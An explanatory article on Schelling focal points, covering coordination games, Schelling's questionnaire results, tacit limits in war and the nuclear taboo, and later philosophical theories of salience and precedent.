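# Schelling points: what makes a solution stand out, and whether AI developers and governments can coordinate on one

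## Coordination games and the problem of several equilibria

A Schelling point, or focal point, is the option that people converge on when they must match one another's choices and the payoffs alone don't determine which option to take. If two friends lose each other in a crowd and both walk back to the entrance, the entrance is a Schelling point. The term comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who tested the idea on students and colleagues in the 1950s. His best-known question was where to meet a stranger in New York. He set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and scholars have since looked for focal points in law, borders, prices and climate targets. Since 2023 they have also been discussed for artificial intelligence, with researchers, companies and governments proposing limits that rivals might agree to observe.

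Schelling's idea fills a gap in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Understanding the gap requires a few definitions and four small games.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that fixes every player's payoff for each combination of strategies. This definition comes from *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize in economics that Schelling shared with the mathematician Robert Aumann. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, including any concern for another player's income. In the games below, the players choose at the same time and cannot talk beforehand.

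A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer an announcement test, which a set of strategies passes if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies simultaneously. They also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which needs no court because each side does best by keeping to it as long as the others do.

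The definition dates from 1950, when John Nash was a graduate student at Princeton. Until then game theory had dealt mainly with two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, so the choice between them hardly matters. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. He noted at the end of the paper that the equality of payoffs need not hold in general, but his proof gave no way to choose among equilibria with different payoffs.

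### Four games

In each table, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

The simplest case is a pure coordination game, in which all parties want their choices to match but don't care which matching choice they make. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road must each swerve left or right.

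| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equilibria without randomising: both drivers go left, or both go right. In a third, each driver tosses a coin, and they collide half the time. The payoffs give the drivers no basis for choosing between left and right.

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where.

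| | Film | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| **Film** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Concert** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This game also has two equilibria without randomising, and each person again does best by matching the other. But each now has a different favourite, and the payoffs are symmetric, so they give no reason to choose one over the other. In the randomised equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3, and they meet only four times in nine. Each then expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by going along with the other's favourite. Both therefore have reason to welcome any hint that settles which equilibrium they choose, even if it is the other person's favourite.

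The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents a game of the same form about two distrustful generals, though it doesn't use the name.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Peace** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

A general who expects the other to choose peace does best by choosing peace too, getting 4 instead of 3. A general who expects war does best by choosing war, getting 2 instead of 0. So both (Peace, Peace) and (War, War) are equilibria. Here the payoffs do give two reasons for choosing between them, but each reason favors a different equilibrium.

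One is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives no player less and at least one player more, as peace does here, with 4 each against 2 each. The other is risk dominance, which depends on how badly a player fares when wrong about the other side. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher average payoff when each player thinks the other equally likely to do either thing. Peace then averages (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and war averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, so war is risk-dominant. If p is the probability that the other general keeps the peace, peace is the better choice only when 4p exceeds 3p + 2(1 − p), which requires p to be above 2/3. A general who is 60 per cent sure of the other's good intentions should therefore prepare for war, and so should a general who suspects the other of being only 60 per cent sure.

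Game theorists disagree about which criterion should take priority. Schelling thought peace the most plausible outcome if both sides were rational, made no mistakes and knew each other's payoffs, but he also thought a little nervousness could spread from one side to the other until peace collapsed. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined the two criteria, at first gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi reversed that judgment in 1995. Talk is of limited help because a general who intends war gets 3 if the other keeps the peace and only 2 otherwise. Generals would therefore promise peace whether or not they intended to keep it.

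The last game is the prisoner's dilemma. It grew out of an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, and Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. These are the Academy's numbers:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

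Defecting gives a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and in a single play of this game a focal point has no equilibria to select among. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but it fails the announcement test because each would want to reconsider on hearing the other's plan. People in experiments often cooperate to some degree, as Holt and Roth point out, but such cooperation is hard to keep up.

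A small change in payoffs can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the reward for mutual peace in the generals' table drops from 4 to 2.5, war becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Whether a real rivalry leaves room for a focal point can therefore depend on whether a party that breaks the bargain alone does better than it would have if everyone had kept it.

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium when it is played once, but infinitely many when it is repeated endlessly between players who care about their long-run average payoff, which makes the problem of selecting one harder. The players can sustain any average payoffs that the table can produce and that give each of them at least 1, because each can punish a breach by defecting later. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem, and the Academy credits its precise form to Aumann (1959).

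### Why payoffs cannot settle pure coordination

Neither criterion from the stag hunt selects an equilibrium in the drivers' game, because the two equilibria have the same payoffs and a mistake is equally bad in each. Adding options makes coordination harder. Suppose two people must each choose one of k options, and both win a prize if they match. Of the k² possible pairs of choices, k are matches, so two people who choose at random match with probability 1/k. The probability is the same if only one of them chooses at random, since that person has a 1/k chance of picking whatever the other picked. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of naming a number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

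Players who consider only payoffs cannot raise that figure by reasoning better. Swapping the numbers 7 and 62 throughout the payoff table leaves it unchanged, so any argument from payoffs for choosing 7 applies equally to 62. Payoffs therefore give the players no reason to prefer one number to another, and they can only pick at random.

Thinking harder about the other person doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through an example of Schelling's in which a couple, Liz and Robert, lose each other in a department store with four floors. Robert has reason to go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, so he must consider what she expects of him, then what she thinks he expects of her, and so on. The same reasoning applies equally well to the third floor, so no step of it favours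 one floor over another.

Real couples succeed more than one time in four. If both like cappuccino and each knows the other does, they both go to the coffee bar, using knowledge that the payoff table leaves out.

### Salience, focal points and common knowledge

They have used a label, meaning the name, position or description of an option, which does not affect its payoff. "Coffee bar" is a label, and so is "first on the list". Salience means standing out from the alternatives for reasons other than payoff. A focal point is the equilibrium that parties expect one another to choose because it stands out. Aharon and colleagues report that people in the number game often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Since 1969, researchers have proposed rival theories of why those numbers stand out and how a person gets from "this one stands out" to "so I should choose it".

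An option that stands out to only one player doesn't help the players coordinate. Aharon and colleagues make this precise by giving each player a function that assigns every equilibrium a salience score. If the players share the same function and one equilibrium scores highest, that equilibrium is the focal point. If there are two equilibria and each player's function scores a different one far higher, the game has no single focal point, even though the choice seems obvious to each player.

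The shared knowledge has to be common knowledge, which is stronger than mutual knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but each believes that nobody else has heard. The delay is then mutual knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge once a student announces it to the class. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its first full treatment in *Convention* (1969), two years after a technical report by Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis.

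The extra layers can change what people do, as an old puzzle about a barbecue shows. Two of the guests have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everyone can see at least one messy guest, so everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook says aloud that at least one person is messy, and promises to keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy guest then reasons that if they were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin. At the second ring both wipe their faces. The cook's remark gave nobody a new fact about the sauce, but without it the bell could have kept ringing without either messy guest working out that they were messy.

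Common knowledge that both will go to the coffee bar would give Liz and Robert each a decisive reason to go. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and some philosophers doubt that anybody ever fully meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, that may describe real people better. People can also coordinate with much less. In the drivers' game, swerving left is the better choice once a driver thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. When there are many options, each person need only pick the one the other is most likely to pick. But in the generals' game, peace is the better choice only if a general is more than two-thirds confident that the other will choose it too.

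### Measuring coordination

Experimenters need a number for how well a group coordinates. The usual one is the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from the group made the same choice. Aharon and colleagues take it from Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, an experimental test of two rival theories. If n people choose and m_j of them pick option j, then

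coordination index = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the options. The formula is a matter of counting. There are n(n − 1) ways to draw a first person and then a second, and m_j(m_j − 1) of those ways yield two people who both chose option j.

Suppose ten people split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of people, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 chose the same option, so the index is 36/90 = 0.40.

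Whether 0.40 is good depends on how many options there were. Random choice would give 1/3 on average with three options and 0.01 with a hundred. The normalised index therefore multiplies the result by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1 on average. The ten people score 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, a little better than chance. If they had split 4, 3 and 3, the most even split possible, they would have scored 0.8. The highest possible score is the number of options, so complete agreement scores 3 with three options and 5 with five. Comparing scores between questions with different numbers of options therefore requires some care.

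People can also get a high score without trying to coordinate, if most of them like the same option best. To separate shared preferences from deliberate coordination, experimenters put the same question to people who have no reason to match and to people who earn money only if they match, and compare the results.

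## Schelling's questionnaires and limited war, 1957–1966

Schelling developed the idea of focal points to solve a problem in military strategy. A limited war needs limits that both sides accept, but enemies at war can hardly negotiate and have little reason to believe each other. Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, argued that they could still reach an understanding without words. To show that such understandings were possible, he began with an easier case, in which people want the same thing and need only match each other's choices. He reprinted the article as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, and the footnotes in the later edition, Schelling (1980), give the scores.

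### Matching a stranger's answer

Schelling tried his puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample in New Haven, Connecticut, where he taught at Yale. Each person had to match a partner or a group without communicating. About forty people answered most of the questions, but only eight tried the map puzzle.

| Question | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails? | Heads | 36 of 42 |
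| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 | 7, just ahead of 100, with 13 third | 37 of 41 chose one of these three |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Where would you meet someone in New York City? | The information booth at Grand Central Station | More than half |
| At what time? | Noon | Nearly everyone |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which you all receive if you all name the same one | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
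| Divide $100 between piles A and B as your partner does | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, given the results of the first | The leader in the first | 20 of 22 |
| Find your partner after you both parachute into the area on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

Most of these scores are far better than chance. Two people drawn at random from the sample would have agreed on heads or tails 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two people tossing coins. Both would have ticked the top left square 34 per cent of the time, compared with a 6 per cent chance of matching on any square if they had ticked at random.

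In the ballot question, Robinson had 29 votes in the first round and Jones had 28, and that one-vote lead was enough for nearly everyone to choose Robinson. Schelling then wrote a version in which the two tied at 28, intending to show how hard a tie makes coordination. But 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

Respondents agreed less when asked to name a sum of money. Only 12 of 41 chose a million dollars, although all but three named some power of ten. Two of the three exceptions were $64 and $64,000, both famous quiz-show prizes at the time.

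### When the prizes differ

Schelling next gave his respondents a reason to disagree. In a new version of heads or tails, player A would get $3 and player B $2 if both chose heads, and the prizes switched if both chose tails. This game has the same structure as the battle of the sexes. Of the 22 people who played A, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 who played B. Most of the Bs gave up their chance at the larger prize, and they were right to do so because, against those As, heads was worth an average of 16/22 × $2 = $1.45 to a B and tails only 6/22 × $3 = $0.82.

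The conflict of interest still lowered the chance that a randomly drawn A and B would match, from 75 per cent when the prizes were equal to 58 per cent. On average, A would have won $1.66 and B $1.25. Each would have averaged $1.25 if both had tossed coins, so nearly all the benefit of having a focal point went to A.

Players coordinated better when one answer stood out more clearly. In one game, three players, holding the letters A, B and C, each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the holder of the first letter got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of the 12 players holding A wrote ABC, as did 10 of the 12 holding B and 14 of the 16 holding C, who stood to get the least from it. Three players drawn at random, one for each letter, would have agreed on ABC 55 per cent of the time, whereas three people writing random orders would match once in 36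 tries.

In another game, one player had a sheet with an X on it and the other had a blank sheet. The first could erase the X and the second could add one. They won only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X. The player holding that sheet then got $3 and the other got $2. Eighteen of the 22 people with an X left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with a blank sheet left it blank. When two players had to divide $100 by writing down claims that totaled no more than that, 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

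Schelling also tested what happens when one side speaks first. Two players had to choose the same letter out of five, each knowing only their own prizes. One proposed R, the best letter for them, just before the organiser cut off the conversation. Five of the eight in the proposer's position chose R, as did eight of the nine in the other position. In a variant of the parachute problem, A knew where B had landed, but B didn't know where A was. Most of the Bs stayed where they were, and nearly all the As walked the whole way to them.

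Schelling concluded from these answers that neither player can gain by outwitting the other, because each loses by doing anything the other doesn't expect. A player who dislikes the obvious choice usually takes it anyway, since there is no other choice on which the two could coordinate. The result need not be fair, and a player can benefit from being impossible to contact.

The polls were too informal to be conclusive. Schelling paid nobody for matching, so his respondents lost nothing by conceding a dollar. His groups were small, and people in one university town may share more habits and landmarks than strangers usually do. He also had no comparison group answering the same questions without needing to match, so his scores don't show whether respondents were deliberately coordinating or were just in the habit of saying "heads" or writing "1". He chose puzzles he considered typical of the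 ones people can solve, so the scores are a poor guide to how often real situations have a focal point. Other researchers later ran experiments with real money. From 1979 they used unequal prizes, and from 1994 they repeated Schelling's matching questions.

### Where prominence comes from

Schelling thought that finding a focal point takes imagination more than logic, and that poets might be better at it than logicians. But he identified several things that make an option prominent.

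Schelling considered uniqueness essential. When he gave people a map with many houses and one crossroads, they went to the crossroads, but when the map had many crossroads and one house, most went to the house. On one such map, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. If a map has three similar houses, two people who both decide to meet at a house have only one chance in three of picking the same one, even if houses are more eye-catching than crossroads.

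Equal shares stand out because they are symmetrical, and round numbers and plain formulas stand out because they are simple. In one question, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree, without talking, on how to split a $25 tax bill. Five of the six respondents given the higher income and seven of the ten given the lower one chose to split it 15–10, in proportion to income. They might have preferred to tax the richer person at a higher rate, but no particular higher rate stood out.

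Precedent and convention also matter. People say "heads or tails" and "A, B, C" in that order, and Schelling thought this explained the preference for heads and for alphabetical order. The status quo is more obvious than any change to it, so the players with an X kept it. A first proposal can work the same way if nobody has time to make another.

These influences can compete. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits to the tax question, most people on both incomes switched to an equal split. Equality and proportion are both simple rules, and he could not tell in advance how much extra detail would move people from one to the other. His list is therefore more useful for explaining answers than for predicting them.

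Prominence also depends on who the players are. Ordinary people lost in a circular field might meet at its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Schelling's respondents probably chose Grand Central partly because they lived in New Haven. In 2005 the Marginal Revolution blog post *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?* noted that trains had become less important and suggested alternatives such as the Empire State Building and Times Square. Its author still picked the station clock, but only because Schelling had made it famous.

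### Bargaining when people can talk

Schelling saw the same pattern in open negotiations, where people can talk and have no obvious need for such hints. A car salesman who works out a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 practically invites the customer to ask for $7.63 off. Negotiators offer to split the difference even when the difference is large. During the Second World War, governments considered many formulas for funding a new relief agency, UNRRA, and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product. A few years after the war, several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on 50–50.

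He starts from the fact that most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose a seller would take as little as $200 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay as much as $300. At any price in between, at least one of them would still accept a worse price, and the other may well know it. Each holds out only if they expect the other to give way, which depends on what the other expects of them, and so on. They can settle only at a price from which neither expects the other to retreat. A conspicuous price is a good candidate because a negotiator can defend it by asking, "If not here, where?" For the same reason, a negotiator who comes down from a 60 per cent share to 50 can credibly refuse to go lower, but one who comes down to 49 will seem likely to keep conceding.

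This also explains why a mediator's suggestion has influence. In another of Schelling's questions, one person has lost $16 and another has found it. Each must write down a claim, and both lose everything if the claims add up to more than $16. The owner has offered a $2 reward, and the finder has demanded half. A respected mediator then suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and tells each that the other has heard or will hear the same suggestion. All eight owners and all seven finders claimed exactly those amounts. The mediator could not impose the split and gave hardly any argument for it, but each side knew that the other was given the same suggestion, and no other split had the same standing.

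Negotiators can therefore gain a lot before bargaining begins by influencing how people see the problem. A committee dividing a cost may think of different precedents depending on whether it calls the shares "dues" or "taxes". If negotiators cannot make their preferred outcome look obvious, they can introduce enough complications to obscure the outcome that does.

Real negotiations are difficult evidence for this theory, because people may agree on an equal split because it is fair or because the two sides are equally strong. Schelling replied that people choose equal shares even when they cannot talk. Fairness could still explain that, but his question about the two piles comes closer to ruling it out. Players who divided the money the same way each received $100, whatever the division, so fairness was not at stake, and 36 of 41 people still chose 50–50. Equality can therefore coordinate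 expectations by itself. The answers don't show how much this contributes to equal splits in real negotiations, and Schelling accepted that when people can talk, focal points have less force and may be different.

### Limits in war

One questionnaire item was already about soldiers. Two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get without fighting. Each must order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders, and they clash if the lines overlap or leave a sizeable gap. Fourteen of the 22 people on one side chose the river, as did 14 people on the other side. The remaining 15 people drew 14 different lines. Of the 56 possible pairings of these people across the two sides, only one would have avoided a clash.

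According to Schelling, rivers can work like this in real wars too. An army that falls back to a river can make a stand there without its enemy expecting a further retreat. An advancing army can push its enemy back to the river without seeming to want everything beyond it. In open country, no line has this advantage over one a mile away.

Schelling concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. His clearest example was poison gas, which armies used in the First World War but refrained from using in the Second, largely without any formal agreement. They could have found other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have made sense. But "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and in what circumstances. Under a partial limit, an army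 facing its first gas attack could only guess which rule the enemy was following. Since a failed first attempt at a limit might ruin the chance of any other, each side had good reason to keep to the rule that the other was most likely to recognise.

The Korean War of 1950–53 supplied more examples. American-led forces fought for the South and Chinese troops for the North, yet the fighting stayed on the peninsula, which is surrounded mostly by sea and separated from China for most of their border by the Yalu River. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China. The Chinese seem to have had a matching rule that bombing raids should start from North Korea. Schelling (2005) reports in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. When the front stalled, the thirty-eighth parallel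 was a natural place to stop, and Schelling thought the main alternative was the peninsula's narrow waist. Nobody used atomic weapons, and he doubted that the two sides could have kept to a limit on the size of such weapons.

The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. "No troops" is a clear limit, unlike "a few troops", even though an economist could object that equipment and manpower are interchangeable.

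The Korean examples are open to other explanations. Both sides crossed the thirty-eighth parallel before the front settled near it, and the Yalu did not stop the Chinese army from entering the war. The American government also feared a wider war with China, which was reason enough to stay south of the river. Schelling agreed that fear of the enemy's response kept armies behind such lines, but he argued that the response depends on what a crossing means to the side that suffers it. A country that tolerates a small incursion has no obvious later point at which to object, so it may respond forcefully even to a small one. He claimed only that his analysis showed where to look for the terms of an agreement, not how likely the two sides were to reach one. Governments may refuse to discuss limits beforehand, because an enemy that expects an unlimited war will take fewer risks.

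Schelling devoted a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966) to what he called the idiom of military action. In a passage from the book that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he finds some common interest between the adversaries even at the end of the Second World War. Japan could no longer win but could still increase American losses, and the United States wanted a Japanese government capable of ordering its soldiers to surrender. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* says he distinguished sharply between limited war, in which both sides can reach an acceptable outcome, and all-out war, in which one side gains everything and the other loses everything. The example of Japan suggests that he saw room for bargaining in both.

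### Why nuclear weapons have gone unused

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops, and some strategists regarded these as just another form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling answered that such small weapons would make a partial limit on nuclear use hard to keep. Nuclear weapons came in a continuous range of sizes, and armies could use them on many kinds of target, so no limit stood out except not using them at all.

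Schelling proposed a test like his questionnaires. Each person in a group would write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they liked, and they would win a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that few others, if any, would match a complicated limit. He also thought that governments could strengthen the line between nuclear and conventional weapons by agreeing to stop nuclear tests, or weaken it by using nuclear explosives to move earth. He warned that much of the inhibition against using nuclear weapons might disappear if anyone used them even once.

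In his Nobel lecture, Schelling gave the historical case for regarding the non-use of nuclear weapons as a convention. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues they should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and later that year he spoke of removing the taboo on using nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower approved a policy under which they would be as available as other munitions. Schelling took this as evidence that the inhibition was already real, since Dulles would not otherwise have needed to attack it. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought each year without nuclear use had added to the value of the tradition.

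The most telling cases are wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation may be enough to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other, but it does less to explain why the Soviet Union accepted a damaging defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Schelling could not recall any public discussion of whether it might. He also noted that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on non-nuclear forces in Europe while officially denying that a war there could stay non-nuclear. But he did not think the tradition of not using nuclear weapons was bound to survive. If Truman had used them in Korea, the horror might have strengthened the inhibition, or the weapons might have come to seem ordinary and effective.

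Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, objects that focal points are not natural and that somebody had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Shortly after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She traces the change in attitudes to political work as well as to strategy. In 1946 Truman put the bombs under a civilian commission instead of the military. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction. A Soviet-backed petition to ban the bomb, launched in 1950, gathered 500 million signatures. The American government resisted a ban on use throughout, so the line was not simply a rule the strongest country chose for its own benefit.

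This history fills a gap in Schelling's account more than it refutes it. He had already written that prominence depends on time, place and people, and that the nuclear distinction rested on tradition, not physics. Tannenwald includes repeated non-use among the ways the taboo grew. Why leaders hold back remains in dispute. Tannenwald sees the taboo as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and over time this belief changes what leaders and countries want. Schelling also spoke of abhorrence, but a convention can survive without it as long as leaders think the shared limit is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking it.

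The two explanations make different predictions when a nuclear weapon would be especially useful. Its advantages might sway someone who is keeping to a useful convention, but should not sway someone who finds its use unthinkable. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to study how Americans choose between nuclear and conventional weapons. Respondents were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying critical targets. The public's aversion was weak and had few features of a taboo. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

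That fear of precedent is close to Schelling's argument, so the result counts against a moral taboo among the public more than against a convention. It is weaker evidence about the officials who would make the decision, whose beliefs and institutions are central to Tannenwald's account. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes many later studies that use surveys to compare the risk of nuclear retaliation and moral constraint as explanations for restraint, and others that use war games. Schelling's kind of convention fits neither explanation well, because it can restrain a country that faces no nuclear retaliation and has no moral objection to using nuclear weapons.

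The political scientist Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, described later survey experiments in the United States and India. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory, and Schwartz randomly varied which country carried out the nuclear attack. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported the attack, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out than when their own country did. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the threat of nuclear retaliation by the target could not have held respondents back.

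## Theories of why an option stands out, from 1969

Schelling's respondents matched one another far more often than they would have by chance, but he gave no general account of why a rational player should choose the option that stands out. The American philosopher David Lewis offered one in his 1969 book *Convention*, which also analysed common knowledge. Most later theories began as attempts to fill gaps left by Lewis or his successors.

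### Precedent

Lewis wanted to explain how a population can keep solving the same coordination problem without agreeing on a solution. One of his examples was Oberlin, Ohio, where for a time local telephone calls were cut off after three minutes. To resume a call, one person had to call back while the other waited, and it was the original caller who called back. Lewis called this a convention, a pattern of behaviour that reliably brings people to one of several equilibria.

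Lewis began with strangers who face a new problem once. They might choose the salient option as a last resort. Each might also expect the other to do this, or expect the other to expect it of them. Either expectation would give a player reason to choose the salient option. Lewis thought real cases were probably a mixture of all these.

Lewis treats precedent as one kind of salience, in which an equilibrium stands out because people reached it last time. An Oberlin resident whose call drops remembers that calls have resumed smoothly when the original caller called back, and assumes that the other person remembers this too. Thinking about what the other person expects then strengthens the case for following the custom. The same kind of thinking didn't help Liz and Robert find each other in the department store because they had no past meeting to start from. Shared experience provides a basis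 for common knowledge, as the cook's announcement did at the barbecue. *Convention* had limited influence on economists. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) argues that game theorists took up common knowledge only after others had formulated it independently, and so overlooked some of the most valuable parts of Lewis's theory.

No two calls are alike, so people can follow a precedent only by analogy, and countless analogies fit any set of past cases. The economist Robert Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has made four calls that dropped and successfully called back each time. Then somebody calls the newcomer and that call drops too. The rules "I call back" and "the caller calls back" fit the four earlier calls equally well. The newcomer should bet that the caller will call back, since a town is unlikely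 to have a rule about one resident. Lewis answered that people mostly notice the same analogies, the ones that strike them as natural. This is a claim about psychology, and Lewis never tried to show that reason requires anybody to follow a precedent or to choose what stands out.

### Gilbert's objection

Several philosophers influenced by Lewis did think that reason required it. Gilbert (1989) argued in *Rationality and Salience* that they were wrong. In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. They go free if they press the same colour and die otherwise. The kidnapper then plays them a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red. Red now stands out to both of them. Gilbert supposes that they are perfect reasoners who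 want to live, that all of this is common knowledge, and that they know nothing else that bears on the choice.

Sally should press red if Joe will. When she works through his reasoning to find out whether he will, she learns only that he should press red if she will. Estimating probabilities doesn't help, because she has no reason to think he is more likely to press red than blue. It would help to know that people usually choose what stands out, but Gilbert excludes that knowledge to see whether reason alone could produce the habit. In another version, red stands out for a different reason: the radio reports that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red, so neither will press it under any circumstances.

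The philosopher Jane Heal argued in 1978 that both players have good reason to choose the salient option because it is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replied that Sally and Joe would also coordinate if they both pressed blue. She agreed that if anything can help them, it must be salience, but said it doesn't follow that salience does help.

David Gauthier had made a subtler proposal in 1975. Sally and Joe could stop distinguishing between the colours other than red and consider just two options, pressing red or pressing a button at random. Pressing at random succeeds with probability 1/4 whatever the other person does. Pressing red also succeeds with probability 1/4 if the other person presses at random, but it is certain to succeed if they press red, so it is never worse and sometimes better. Gilbert answered that Sally has reason to simplify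 the problem this way only if she has reason to think Joe will do the same. If he is still considering all four colours, he may press blue.

Gilbert agreed that people choose what stands out. She suggested that they share an instinct to do so, and that reason gives them no cause to resist it. She also accepted that Lewis's last resort would work, since Sally should press red if she believes that Joe will press it for lack of anything better. But she found this picture disturbing, because both could press red only because each wrongly believed that the other was acting on impulse.

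Gilbert's argument is hard to fault on its own assumptions, but those assumptions exclude most of what real players know about one another. Schelling wanted a theory of good play to use such knowledge, and wrote that it must produce strategies "at least as good as what people can do without them". *Finding the key* (Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez, 2006) defends his account as a sound theory of how rational players coordinate, though not a deductive system like classical game theory. On that view, people who know that others tend to choose what stands out have enough reason to choose it too. Gilbert's result then shows only that they could not have worked this out from the rules of the game and each other's rationality.

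### Making a precedent by chance

Players who share no labels can still coordinate if they get more than one try. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) works out the best way to play some of these repeated games. The players remember every past choice but have no common names for the options, so they can't decide in advance to press "the left button". Their first choices must be random, as *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves for players without labels.

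Suppose that Ann and Bob each have the same two buttons and win when they press the same one.

1. In the first round both press at random, and they match with probability 1/2.
2. If they match, one button has become the one they both pressed. They now have a precedent and can keep pressing that button.
3. If they miss, each can either stay with the same button or switch to the other person's. They are in identical positions, so any argument for switching applies to both. If both stay they miss again, and if both switch they also miss again. All they can do is randomise once more.

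The chance that they still haven't matched after n rounds is (1/2)^n, or about one in a thousand after ten. On average they need two rounds, but no number of rounds guarantees a match.

With three buttons they do better. If they press different buttons in the first round, exactly one button remains that neither has pressed, and both can press it in the second. They never need more than two rounds, and the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.67. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) extended these results to any number of options in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*.

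| Options | Lowest possible average number of rounds | Fewest rounds that guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |

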